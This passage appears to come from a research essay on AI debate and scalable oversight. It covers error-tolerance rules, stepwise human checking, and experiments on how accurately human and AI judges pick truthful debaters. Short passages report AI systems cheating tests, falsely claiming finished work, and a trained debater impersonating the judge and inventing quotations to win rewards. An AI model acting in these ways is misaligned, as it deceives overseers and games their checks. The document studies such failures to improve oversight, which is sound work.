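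To see why this helps, suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion. The only questions are whether each paper supports it, and all 99 questions are equally likely. If ε is 5%, Bob may overwrite four answers. Suppose people also make up to four mistakes.

| Papers that really support the conclusion | Papers people say support it | Count after Bob overwrites four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
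| 48 | 52 | 48 | Alice loses, rightly |
| 52 | 52 | 48 | Alice loses, wrongly |
| 66 | 62 | 58 | Alice wins, rightly |

Suppose people report that 52 papers support the conclusion. If only 48 do, people have wrongly accepted four papers, and Bob corrects them. If 52 do, Bob replaces four correct answers with wrong ones and defeats a true claim. Nobody running the debate can tell the two cases apart, because people report the same number in both.

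An honest Alice may face four human mistakes as well as Bob's four changes, so she can be sure of winning only with at least 58 papers. In general, she may face wrong answers on up to a fraction 2ε of the questions. This adds to the limits that other debate protocols already place on sensitive arguments.

The rule therefore makes the protocol safer but also causes it to reject some true claims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff in prover-estimator debate, which returns no answer when a small change in the inputs could overturn the result. Occasionally returning no answer does no harm, but a protocol that usually did so would be of little use.

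### Which questions to count

The example was easy because the 99 papers were the only questions. In practice, the designer has to decide what ε is a fraction of. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, which might consist of the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, which consists of the questions that trained debaters put to the human.

People's error rate on everyday questions can be very different from their error rate on the questions that come up in debates. Suppose people are wrong about one everyday question in 1,000. If Alice learns to steer every dispute towards those questions, the human will be wrong every time. If a designer relied on the everyday error rate and let Bob overwrite 0.1% of the questions in debates, Bob would have far too little power to correct this.

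Letting Bob overwrite the answers to 0.1% of everyday questions instead would give him far too much power. Questions about the 99 papers are a negligible share of all the questions people receive, so he could overwrite every answer about the papers and defeat any claim Alice made. Wei Dai makes this objection in a comment on Irving's post. His example is a debate about whether one particular computer program will eventually stop, with an oracle that can answer that question for any program. The answers relevant to that one program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob can overwrite them all. Alice then loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle.

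Suppose a human errs on a fraction ε of everyday questions, and no question is more than *k* times as likely in a debate as in everyday life. Then the human's error rate in debates is at most *k*ε. If ε is 0.1% and *k* is 100, the human could err on up to 10% of debate questions. For debates on obscure subjects, *k* could be enormous, because debaters will ask questions that people rarely ask otherwise.

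The induced distribution looks like the better choice. Irving notes that developers can always find it by watching the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural one. They would still have to assume that people are right about all but ε of those questions. The distribution may also shift as training continues, partly in response to Bob's new power, so developers would need to measure it more than once.

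Bob also needs some way to state his choice. A list with an entry for every possible question would be far too long, so Irving replaces it with a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff:

1. The debate begins with a question, and the protocol saves a copy of Bob as he is at that moment.
2. Software draws questions from μ and asks Cliff whether he would reject the human's answer to each. If he rejects too many, he breaks the rule.
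3. Alice and Bob debate. When they reach a question for the human, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether Bob may set the answer.

Cliff starts from the same saved state every time, so he can't use up his allowance on whichever questions turn out to matter. Testing him should also take few resources, since it requires no human time. But he has to work out beforehand where people are likely to be wrong, which Irving thinks could be very hard. Building up Cliff's decisions as the debate proceeds might be easier, but different branches of an argument can lead to the same question, so the designer can't just divide the allowance between branches.

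It is also unclear what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob can then protect against an error only if he can describe the affected questions efficiently. UK AISI asks whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit human bias.

### Choosing ε

Wei Dai also asks how anyone could set ε. For many of the questions we would want people to answer, we have no independent source of right answers to compare theirs with.

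Irving offers two replies. Developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams of experts with plenty of time. Comparing these with the usual answers gives some idea of ε, but only if the developers know μ, which is hard. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they want done, then lower it a little, though Irving concedes that this "isn't amazing".

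The second option shows how many wrong answers the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but it doesn't measure how often people answer wrongly. If the protocol stops doing useful work when ε passes 3%, and people get 5% of the questions wrong, the developer will set ε to about 3%. The protocol will then seem to run well, but the guarantee won't apply. The first option at least measures human error, although it will miss any mistakes that the experts share.

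Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argues that a single number is too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, ill or out of their depth, and these mistakes may be fairly random, whereas flattery and other manipulation produce mistakes in a predictable direction. That is a fair description of people, but Irving's crude assumption is useful because a limit that holds wherever the errors fall doesn't require a correct theory of their causes.

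A good theory of human mistakes could still help. For example, if a designer knew that people made most of their mistakes about statistics, the protocol could give Bob more power over statistical questions and less over everything else, so that Alice would lose fewer true claims. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* similarly proposes to model what evaluators mistakenly believe about an AI system's behaviour and to interpret their feedback accordingly. This requires a roughly accurate model of people, whereas a limit on the error rate only has to be right about how often they err.

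### When the person doing the check slips

In Irving's setup, a human answers questions inside a debate between two AI systems. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who has to decide for herself whether to accept a claim from a single large language model (LLM). She decides by making a series of checks, and she may make a mistake in any of them.

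The main example is an LLM's claim that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. The LLM cites the relevant entries, and she compares them with the original records. If the check fails, she rejects the claim. If it passes, she counts it as evidence and either accepts the claim or does another check. She also rejects the claim if she runs out of rounds before she has enough evidence.

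Three numbers describe a check:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes when she carries out the check correctly;
- *c* is the lowest chance that she carries it out correctly;
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest LLM gives her an adequate answer to check.

A false claim is sure to fail only if she does the check correctly and the check exposes the problem, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). The chance that it passes is therefore at most

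*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

This allows for the worst case, in which a botched check always passes a false claim.

She starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/*q̄* after each pass. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim at or below δ, she accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5%.

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that the chance she ever accepts a false claim is at most δ, whatever the LLM does. The proof treats the score as a gambler's money. On a false claim, each check multiplies the score by 1/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄* and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the score doesn't grow on average. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, even if she can stop whenever she likes.

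The second theorem concerns true claims. Suppose *K* passes are enough to reach the threshold and she has time for that many. Then she accepts a true claim from an honest LLM with probability at least

*a*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> × *a*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> × … × *a*<sub>K</sub>*c*<sub>K</sub>.

Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent, but the limits on error have to hold in each round whatever happened earlier.

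A simplified case shows the tension between the two theorems. Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability 0.5, the LLM always answers adequately, and the person wrongly rejects the claim in 2% of checks on true claims.

| Checks she must pass | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81.7% |
| 20 | about 0.0001% | 66.8% |

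Each extra check is another chance to reject a false claim, but it can also reject a true one by mistake. If the human checker also carries out 2% of checks on false claims incorrectly, the maximum chance that a false claim passes a single check, *q̄*, is 0.51, and up to 3.5% of false claims could survive five checks.

Suppose she wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Four checks let through too many false claims and six reject too many true ones, so she has to do exactly five. If she makes a mistake on 3% of checks instead of 2%, no number of checks can guarantee both.

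Zhang and colleagues handle random slips well, but their assumption about human error is in one way stricter than Irving's. Their limit on human error has to hold for every possible check, given the particular answer the LLM has supplied. If the human always gets one kind of check wrong, *c* is zero there and the guarantee fails. Irving allows for questions that people always get wrong, as long as these are rare.

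### Many small checks or one large one

Someone with limited time could instead do one thorough check of the whole claim. This may catch every error if done properly, but it is also harder to do properly.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches on multiplying two 20-by-20 tables of numbers, *A* and *B*. The LLM outputs *C* as the product. For the large check, the person multiplies *A* by *B* with an arithmetic tool and compares every entry with *C*. For a small check, she draws a random column *t* of zeros and ones, works out *B* times *t* and then *A* times the result, and compares this with *C* times *t*. If any entry of *C* is wrong, a random column reveals the error at least half the time. Changing the digit of *t* that multiplies the wrong entry changes the difference between the two results, so at most one of that digit's two values can hide the error.

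They give both methods the same total effort and aim to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

| Method | Most false claims it could accept | Fewest true claims it could accept | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

The full multiplication misses the first target because the human is assumed to do it correctly only 93.8% of the time, compared with about 99% for the small checks. Splitting up the work has drawbacks, since each small check gets a fifth of the effort and has to be more reliable than the full multiplication would need to be.

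Zhang and colleagues chose these error rates for illustration, and the result depends on them. In their model, reliability falls as the mental load of a check rises, and falls more slowly for experts. Halving the assumed load of the full multiplication changes its figures to 3.4% and 96.6%, so it meets both targets and accepts more true claims than the small checks do. Expertise can remove the advantage of small checks in the same way, so the case for small checks is strongest for non-experts.

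Small checks are also much less useful when an error may affect only one part of the answer. In the example, a ten-session schedule has 100 requirements, and a single conflict may break only one. If the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time, she needs 332 passes to accept the schedule at the 5% level. She may prefer to check entries that look suspicious, but the LLM's answers could influence which ones she suspects, so only random draws give her guaranteed evidence. If she makes a random draw in one round out of five, she needs 1,663 passes. At her error rate, even a perfect schedule would almost never get that many, so checking all 100 requirements once would make more sense.

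The random column check works better than the schedule check because one wrong entry in *C* shows up in at least half of the possible checks, whereas one conflict in a schedule may show up in only one of 100. A designer should look for checks like the random column before asking people to do more checks like the schedule one.

The simulations that accompany the theorems used LLMs and no humans. The LLM playing the verifier followed neither the prescribed checks nor the threshold rule. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without revision 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's false initial answers and 67% of its true ones. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the false answers and 25% of the true ones, so acceptance no longer indicated that an answer was true. This suggests that questioning a stronger system helps little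 when the questioner can't judge the replies, but the human error rates remain unknown.

### Measuring the error rates

*q* is often the easiest number in these guarantees to justify. It follows from algebra for the random columns and from the number of requirements for the schedule. The human error rates have to be measured in experiments.

An experimenter could estimate how often a person gets a routine check wrong. If the person got 150 in a row right, we could be 95% confident that her error rate on checks of that kind was below 2%. But Zhang and colleagues point out that an average success rate isn't evidence for the limit they need. An LLM might give accurate answers in a form that makes the next check harder, and she might do much worse on that check than on average. A more relevant experiment would have an LLM try to confuse her while giving accurate answers.

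They also propose a study in which human reviewers would either check a whole claim at once, do small checks on a fixed set of evidence, or do small checks and request evidence as they go. All three groups would have the same claims, tools and total time, so researchers could see whether smaller checks reduce mistakes and whether requesting evidence adds any benefit. UK AISI wants related human experiments on how much small changes in the inputs alter a protocol's outcome.

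The best available way to estimate Irving's ε probably combines two of his suggestions. Developers could train the debaters, collect a random sample of the questions they put to the human judge, and have a slow, expensive panel of experts answer them too. The rate at which the panel and the judge disagreed would estimate human error on the induced distribution of questions, which is the one that matters. The estimate would be too low if the panel made some of the same mistakes as the judge. If the judge were wrong about 4% of the questions and the panel made half of those mistakes and no others, the developers would measure an error rate of only 2%.

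Some questions will be too hard for any panel. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests practising on substitutes with known answers. These could be questions that experts find easy and non-experts find hard, or finished research that is too recent for the AI system to have seen. Such tests are worth doing because they can expose a bad protocol, but they can't establish an error rate for questions that nobody can yet answer, since people may make different mistakes on those.

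### How training concentrates errors

Even an accurate measurement may not stay accurate. Bowkis and colleagues study AI agents that research how to make later AI systems safe, with people judging the results. They argue that training these agents to win human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

Suppose there are 1,000 flawed arguments for some conclusion, and a reviewer would spot the flaw in 950. An AI system that picked one at random would fool her 5% of the time. If training rewards it for her approval, it may learn to use only the 50 whose flaws she misses, and then it fools her every time. Her ability hasn't changed, but a developer who measured her error rate before training would greatly underestimate it afterwards.

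In debate, Bob provides some protection because he gains by exposing whatever Alice is exploiting. But if the judge has a systematic bias, she may not believe him. Irving's rule is designed for this case, since it lets Bob overrule a judge he can't persuade. It works only if he can tell in advance where she will be wrong and if those questions fit within his allowance, and training gives Alice a reason to look for questions that don't fit.

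Bowkis and colleagues' argument is plausible, but they offer little direct evidence that errors have already concentrated in reviewers' blind spots. They cite developers' reports that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures are evidence that current models will pass off bad work as good, but not that reviewers miss it. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, though they expect this to change as tasks become harder to verify.

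AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers miss because no human colleague would make them. In one example, an agent designs a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal) and puts the word "scheming" in the test file's name, which can reveal the test's purpose to the system being tested. A reviewer used to checking human work might read the code carefully and never think about the file name.

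People can judge every piece of evidence correctly and still combine the pieces badly. Suppose three studies each find that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all three are wrong whenever it is false, the chance is at least 5%. A limit on wrong answers to individual questions doesn't cover the mistake of treating the studies as independent unless one of the questions is whether they are. Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to handle such connections between pieces of evidence.

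They propose an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The share of errors the second team misses would be a better guide to ε than its error rate on ordinary papers, because the first team would have chosen the errors to escape detection. A more capable agent might still hide errors better.

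## How well human judges do in debate experiments

To apply any of these guarantees, a developer needs to know how often people judge wrongly. Most experiments so far have used a cruder measure, the share of people who pick the right side after following a whole debate. The best results are close to 90%, while the most recent are much closer to chance.

### Stories the judge couldn't read

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people hold debates of one or two turns on questions about long stories. The debates didn't make judges more accurate, according to Carro and colleagues.

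*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear benefit from debate. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges had to choose between two answers to a hard question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. They saw just the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story, which software marked as genuine. Each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. Since the stories were fiction, judges couldn't know the answer beforehand, and they nearly always began close to 50:50.

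Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debates also took about a third fewer words than consultancies. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared. Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing, or at deceiving people as a consultant.

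AI debaters soon did better. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo on the same kind of question. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Human judges got 88% of the questions right with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. People who can read the story get at least 89% right, so debate nearly made up for the judges not being able to read it.

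The judges were an unusual group, though. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 paid annotators, trained them, and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. These judges then practised for five weeks before the test.

The verified quotations also made the judges' task much easier. A judge who can trust a quotation only has to decide which answer fits it, not which debater is more honest. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Other experiments suggest that debate helps less when judges can see the text themselves. Part of the 88% accuracy therefore probably comes from debaters finding passages that the judges couldn't look up, which is useful but differs from helping them see through a bad argument.

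### Judges with beliefs of their own

People often already have opinions about medical or technical claims, unlike stories they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues screened 650 people for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and chose 68 as judges, 34 who accepted mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite scientific sources, debated each claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them. Each protocol had 448 sessions of about 11 minutes.

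| Judges | Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Overall, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Rahman and colleagues report that debate had the largest advantage among mainstream judges, who were 15.2 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. But the table shows that debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. The groups differed in how they reacted to a consultant. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when the consultant argued against it, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

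Judges were also less overconfident after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, so judges' stated probabilities were only slightly better than that after debate, and worse after consultancy.

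Carro and colleagues also divided people by belief, but on subjects that few of them knew well. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier rounds. About half of the participants held a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Someone who believes this will also tend to get more specific questions wrong, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market.

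This helps explain why judges were right only 41.3% of the time before the debate, which is worse than guessing. Afterward they were right 57.6% of the time. If the debates had only confused everyone into guessing at random, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, which is more than half of the gain. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, so the final figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The improvement was statistically significant, but we can't be sure that judges ended up better than chance. The judges in the consultancy group happened to start at 51.3%, so they had fewer false beliefs to correct.

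In another condition, judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They got 58.4% right (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), almost the same as judges who answered the question they had read about. This suggests that some judges changed their broader belief about the topic, but the interval is too wide to establish it.

### Votes and discussions

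Carro and colleagues also combined judges into groups. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to more confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the highest accuracy of any protocol for human judges. With weighting, one judge who chooses the true statement with 90% confidence can outvote two who choose the false one with 30% confidence each.

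These figures come from a reanalysis of individual judges' answers, not a new test. The groups improved by nearly 20 points mainly because they started lower than individual judges. When most members share a false belief, a majority vote is wrong more often than the average member. After reading a debate, individual judges in the debate and deliberation conditions combined were right 61.3% of the time. Majority voting added only about one point to that, and weighting added about three more.

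Discussion didn't help judges. When groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after the debate, their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. When a person discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

### Checking an answer the AI has already given

An evaluator will often know which answer the AI system would give and that the system is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation with 106 British freelancers. Each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, knowing it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

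People with the suggestions got 73% right, and people without them got 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done at least as well by always agreeing with it. Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The suggestions may have encouraged this, because experts thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

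A pilot with 192 people used a setup closer to debate. Participants who chatted freely with GPT-3.5 got 69% of questions right, compared with 73% for those who also saw one argument for each answer and 75% for GPT-3.5 alone.

Recchia and colleagues then reconsidered a well-known success from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Such a result doesn't require anyone to catch the model in a mistake. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and would have to guess the rest, while the model gets 75% right on every kind of question. If she answers what she knows and copies the model otherwise, she scores

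0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 82.5%.

That beats the model's 75% and the 65% she would get by guessing. But she provides no oversight on questions she can't answer, and her advantage disappears if the questions become too hard for her to answer any.

In the transcripts for factual questions, people who answered correctly wrote an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people wrote none. This fits the strategy of copying, but the evidence is weak because people probably ask more about questions they find difficult. For questions about long stories, where nobody knew the answer in advance, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

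These results are a reason to compare debate with a stronger baseline than ordinary consultancy. In most debate experiments, the consultant argues for a false answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it is right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the stronger baseline, the model argues for the answer it thinks is right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. Beating it could be hard, judging by Carro and colleagues' data, in which GPT-5.2 picked the true statement 84.8% of the time without a debate and human judges picked it 57.6% of the time with one.

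For a developer who worries that the system may be deceiving people, a consultant who argues for the false answer half the time is a reasonable comparison, and an honest consultant is the wrong one. Researchers should still test a protocol against both, because one that beats only the dishonest consultant may make people less accurate whenever the system is honest.

### When one side argues unfairly

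The debaters in these experiments tried to persuade, but nobody told them to exploit particular weaknesses in human judgment. Liu and colleagues deliberately exploited such weaknesses in debates built from four detective stories. In each of the 68 debates, one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both had the same facts. In 64 of them, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or repeated use of information that had come up first. The other side's speeches stayed the same.

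Judges shifted 8.6 points overall towards the side using a trick (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant alone. Every manipulated debate had first swayed at least one language model, so the result is best read as the effect of pre-tested tricks, which are roughly what training would produce.

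The tricks can help either side, so they reduce accuracy only if dishonest debaters use them more or better. No debate had tricks on both sides, where their effects might have cancelled out.

Only 30% of the participants could say afterwards which side had used a trick. Of those, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing the trick may have protected them, but Liu and colleagues asked about it after the verdict, and people may just be more willing to call an argument biased once they have rejected it.

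Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. Overall, judges were right only about half the time, despite a practice round, comprehension checks and a bonus for the right answer.

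### Why the figures differ

| Experiment | Human judges | What the debaters could draw on | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, mostly student debaters | A story hidden from the judge, with verified quotations | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained and selected annotators | A story hidden from the judge, with verified quotations | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people chosen for their beliefs | Scientific sources | 70% |
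| Carro and colleagues | One-time participants online | The model's own knowledge | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | One-time participants online | A detective story the judge hadn't read | About 52% |

The two best results come from experiments with verified quotations, but their judges also had far more practice. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every debate, and Khan and colleagues gave feedback during training. Carro and colleagues' participants each saw only one debate. Practice with feedback improved play in the auction experiments, and it may have helped here too. Because the studies differed in both the evidence judges saw and how much practice they had, we can't tell how much each contributed.

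Debate length explains less of the difference in judges' accuracy. The failed debates of 2022 had one or two turns, and the successful ones ran to about 900 or 1,000 words. But judges did much worse in Liu and colleagues' debates, which had six speeches, and in Carro and colleagues', which had up to 600 words. Letting the judge take part doesn't seem to help either. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who could ask questions after each round were exactly as accurate as judges who only read a finished transcript. This is surprising, since a judge should know best what confuses her.

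The effect of arguing skill on judges' accuracy depends on the protocol. Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with skilled human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, but less accurate with skilled human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants. In a debate, a skilled opponent is more likely to answer a lie well, but a consultant has no opponent, so skill makes a dishonest one better at hiding the relevant passage.

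Pay differed too. Liu and colleagues paid $0.50 for a correct verdict. Michael and colleagues paid by the hour whatever the result, but ranked judges on a leaderboard by their average score,

log<sub>2</sub> *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is how many times she chose to continue the debate. This rule rewards honest confidence. A judge who is really 80% sure loses 0.72 points on average if she says 80%, apart from the penalty for continuing, and 1.34 if she says 99%. A flat bonus for the right answer gives her no reason to report her confidence carefully. None of these experiments compared ways of paying, so we don't know whether pay affected accuracy.

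How well judges' stated confidence predicted their accuracy also varied. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges gave about two-thirds of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. In Carro and colleagues' study, only 74% of the verdicts above the same cut-off were right. A developer could use confidence to decide which verdicts to trust, but would first have to check how well it predicts accuracy for those judges and that kind of question.

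### AI judges as a comparison

Human judgments are expensive, so researchers often use a weaker language model as the judge. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, AI judges that could not see the stories were right 76% of the time after debate, 54% after consultancy, and 48% unaided. These judges became more accurate as the AI debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

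In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that the comparison with consultancy was flawed because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which guarantees accuracy close to 50%. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy, and also trained a language model to debate. Judges still became more accurate as the debaters improved.

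When the judge can see everything relevant, the results are mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and another, the critic, agree or disagree with the solution. This helped the judge in three of five pairs of models, and only where the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. In those pairs, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it would be worth testing whether people, too, do as well with one checkable criticism as with a long exchange.

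AI judges are poor stand-ins for people in other ways. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, AI judges got 69.8% right, almost the same as people, but they got 78.5% right when instructed to play a person with a particular background and beliefs. Playing a biased person made them more accurate than real people with similar beliefs. Even when average accuracy matches, AI and human judges may be wrong about different claims, and debaters trained with one kind of judge would then learn to exploit mistakes that the other doesn't make.

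Carro and colleagues' AI judges mostly started with high accuracy, probably because they had seen the facts in training. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Discussion also affected AI judges differently from people. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

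In panels of seven copies of one model, judges who held a correct minority answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those who held a wrong one corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed different models, judges abandoned correct minority answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so either kind of variety could have caused the improvement.

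### What debaters learn from a weak judge

So far the debaters have mostly been models instructed to argue. Models trained with rewards for winning can discover the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller, fixed model as the judge. In some runs a single debater, Alice, wrote a solution, and the judge rewarded it if it looked correct. In others, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution and earned the share of the reward that Alice didn't.

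Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, she did this in about 90% of her solutions. Her reward kept rising while the share of problems she solved correctly fell. With Bob, the impersonation didn't appear, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. Her peak accuracy was only slightly higher with Bob (74.7%) than without him (72.6%). Training with the true answers reached 77.3%.

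Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely did, because he gained nothing by conceding. Against an even weaker judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution and wrote his accusations in capitals. In early trials with no word limit, his criticisms grew longer and longer until he won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but left him less room to explain a subtle error.

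A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) also raised accuracy, but the judge became easier to fool as training went on. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by having debaters generate many arguments and keep the ones most likely to win. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic improved it little further.

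These findings may not apply to people, because a fixed model never learns that Bob is bluffing, whereas a person might catch on after a few debates. Even so, one of the tricks that Liu and colleagues tried on human judges was extra length, which Bob discovered without anyone suggesting it.

### Which errors a simpler protocol could remove

The experiments weren't designed to show whether a judge erred because she didn't see her best move, couldn't carry it out, or wanted something else, but the main errors seem to divide among these causes as follows.

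| Error | Probable cause | Could a simpler protocol remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a debate too early | Doesn't see the best move | Yes, by fixing the number of rounds |
| Not asking a consultant for the crucial passage | Doesn't see the best move | Yes, by adding an opponent who will quote it |
| Taking a lack of contrary evidence as proof | Can't carry out the check | Partly, by hiding the AI's answer at first |
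| Siding with jargon or length | Can't carry out the check | Partly, by limiting words and format |
| Holding on to a false belief | Can't weigh the evidence fairly, or doesn't want to | Unclear |
| Copying the AI's answer | Wants a high score, not an independent check | No |

The clearest judging mistake is ending the debate too early. In a third of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates, judges had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters could not respond to the judges' final reasoning. Another round would have lowered a judge's score by 0.05 points, while raising her confidence in the right answer from 80% to 95% would have added 0.25. To see that continuing was worthwhile, she had to imagine what the debaters might still say. With a fixed number of rounds, judges don't have to decide when to stop.

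Debate simplifies the judge's task when a dishonest expert leaves out evidence. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, judges most often erred because they never got a lying consultant to produce the quotation that would have exposed him. To ask for it, they would have had to guess what he was leaving out. In a debate, the judge doesn't need to guess, because the liar's opponent has read the same story and wants to win.

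A simple protocol helps less when the judge can't evaluate the evidence. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers understood that they should look for mistakes and had 20 minutes per question to do so, but they didn't know enough law or surgery to recognise them. Hiding GPT-4's answer until they had done some research might have made them less inclined to confirm it, but it wouldn't have given them the expertise they lacked.

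Copying the AI system is a different problem, because it can be the judge's best move. If the system is right 75% of the time and a judge paid for accuracy can't do better alone, she should copy it. The designer wants her to provide independent evidence about whether the system is right, but she isn't paid for that. Clearer rules would only help her see that she earns the most by copying.

Many wrong verdicts resulted from the honest debater's mistakes rather than the judge's. In 46% of the errors in Michael and colleagues' debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Weak arguments from the honest side were also the most common cause of error in Khan and colleagues' debates. Judges can therefore follow their instructions perfectly and still be wrong if neither debater shows them the passage they need.

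### Accuracy and understanding

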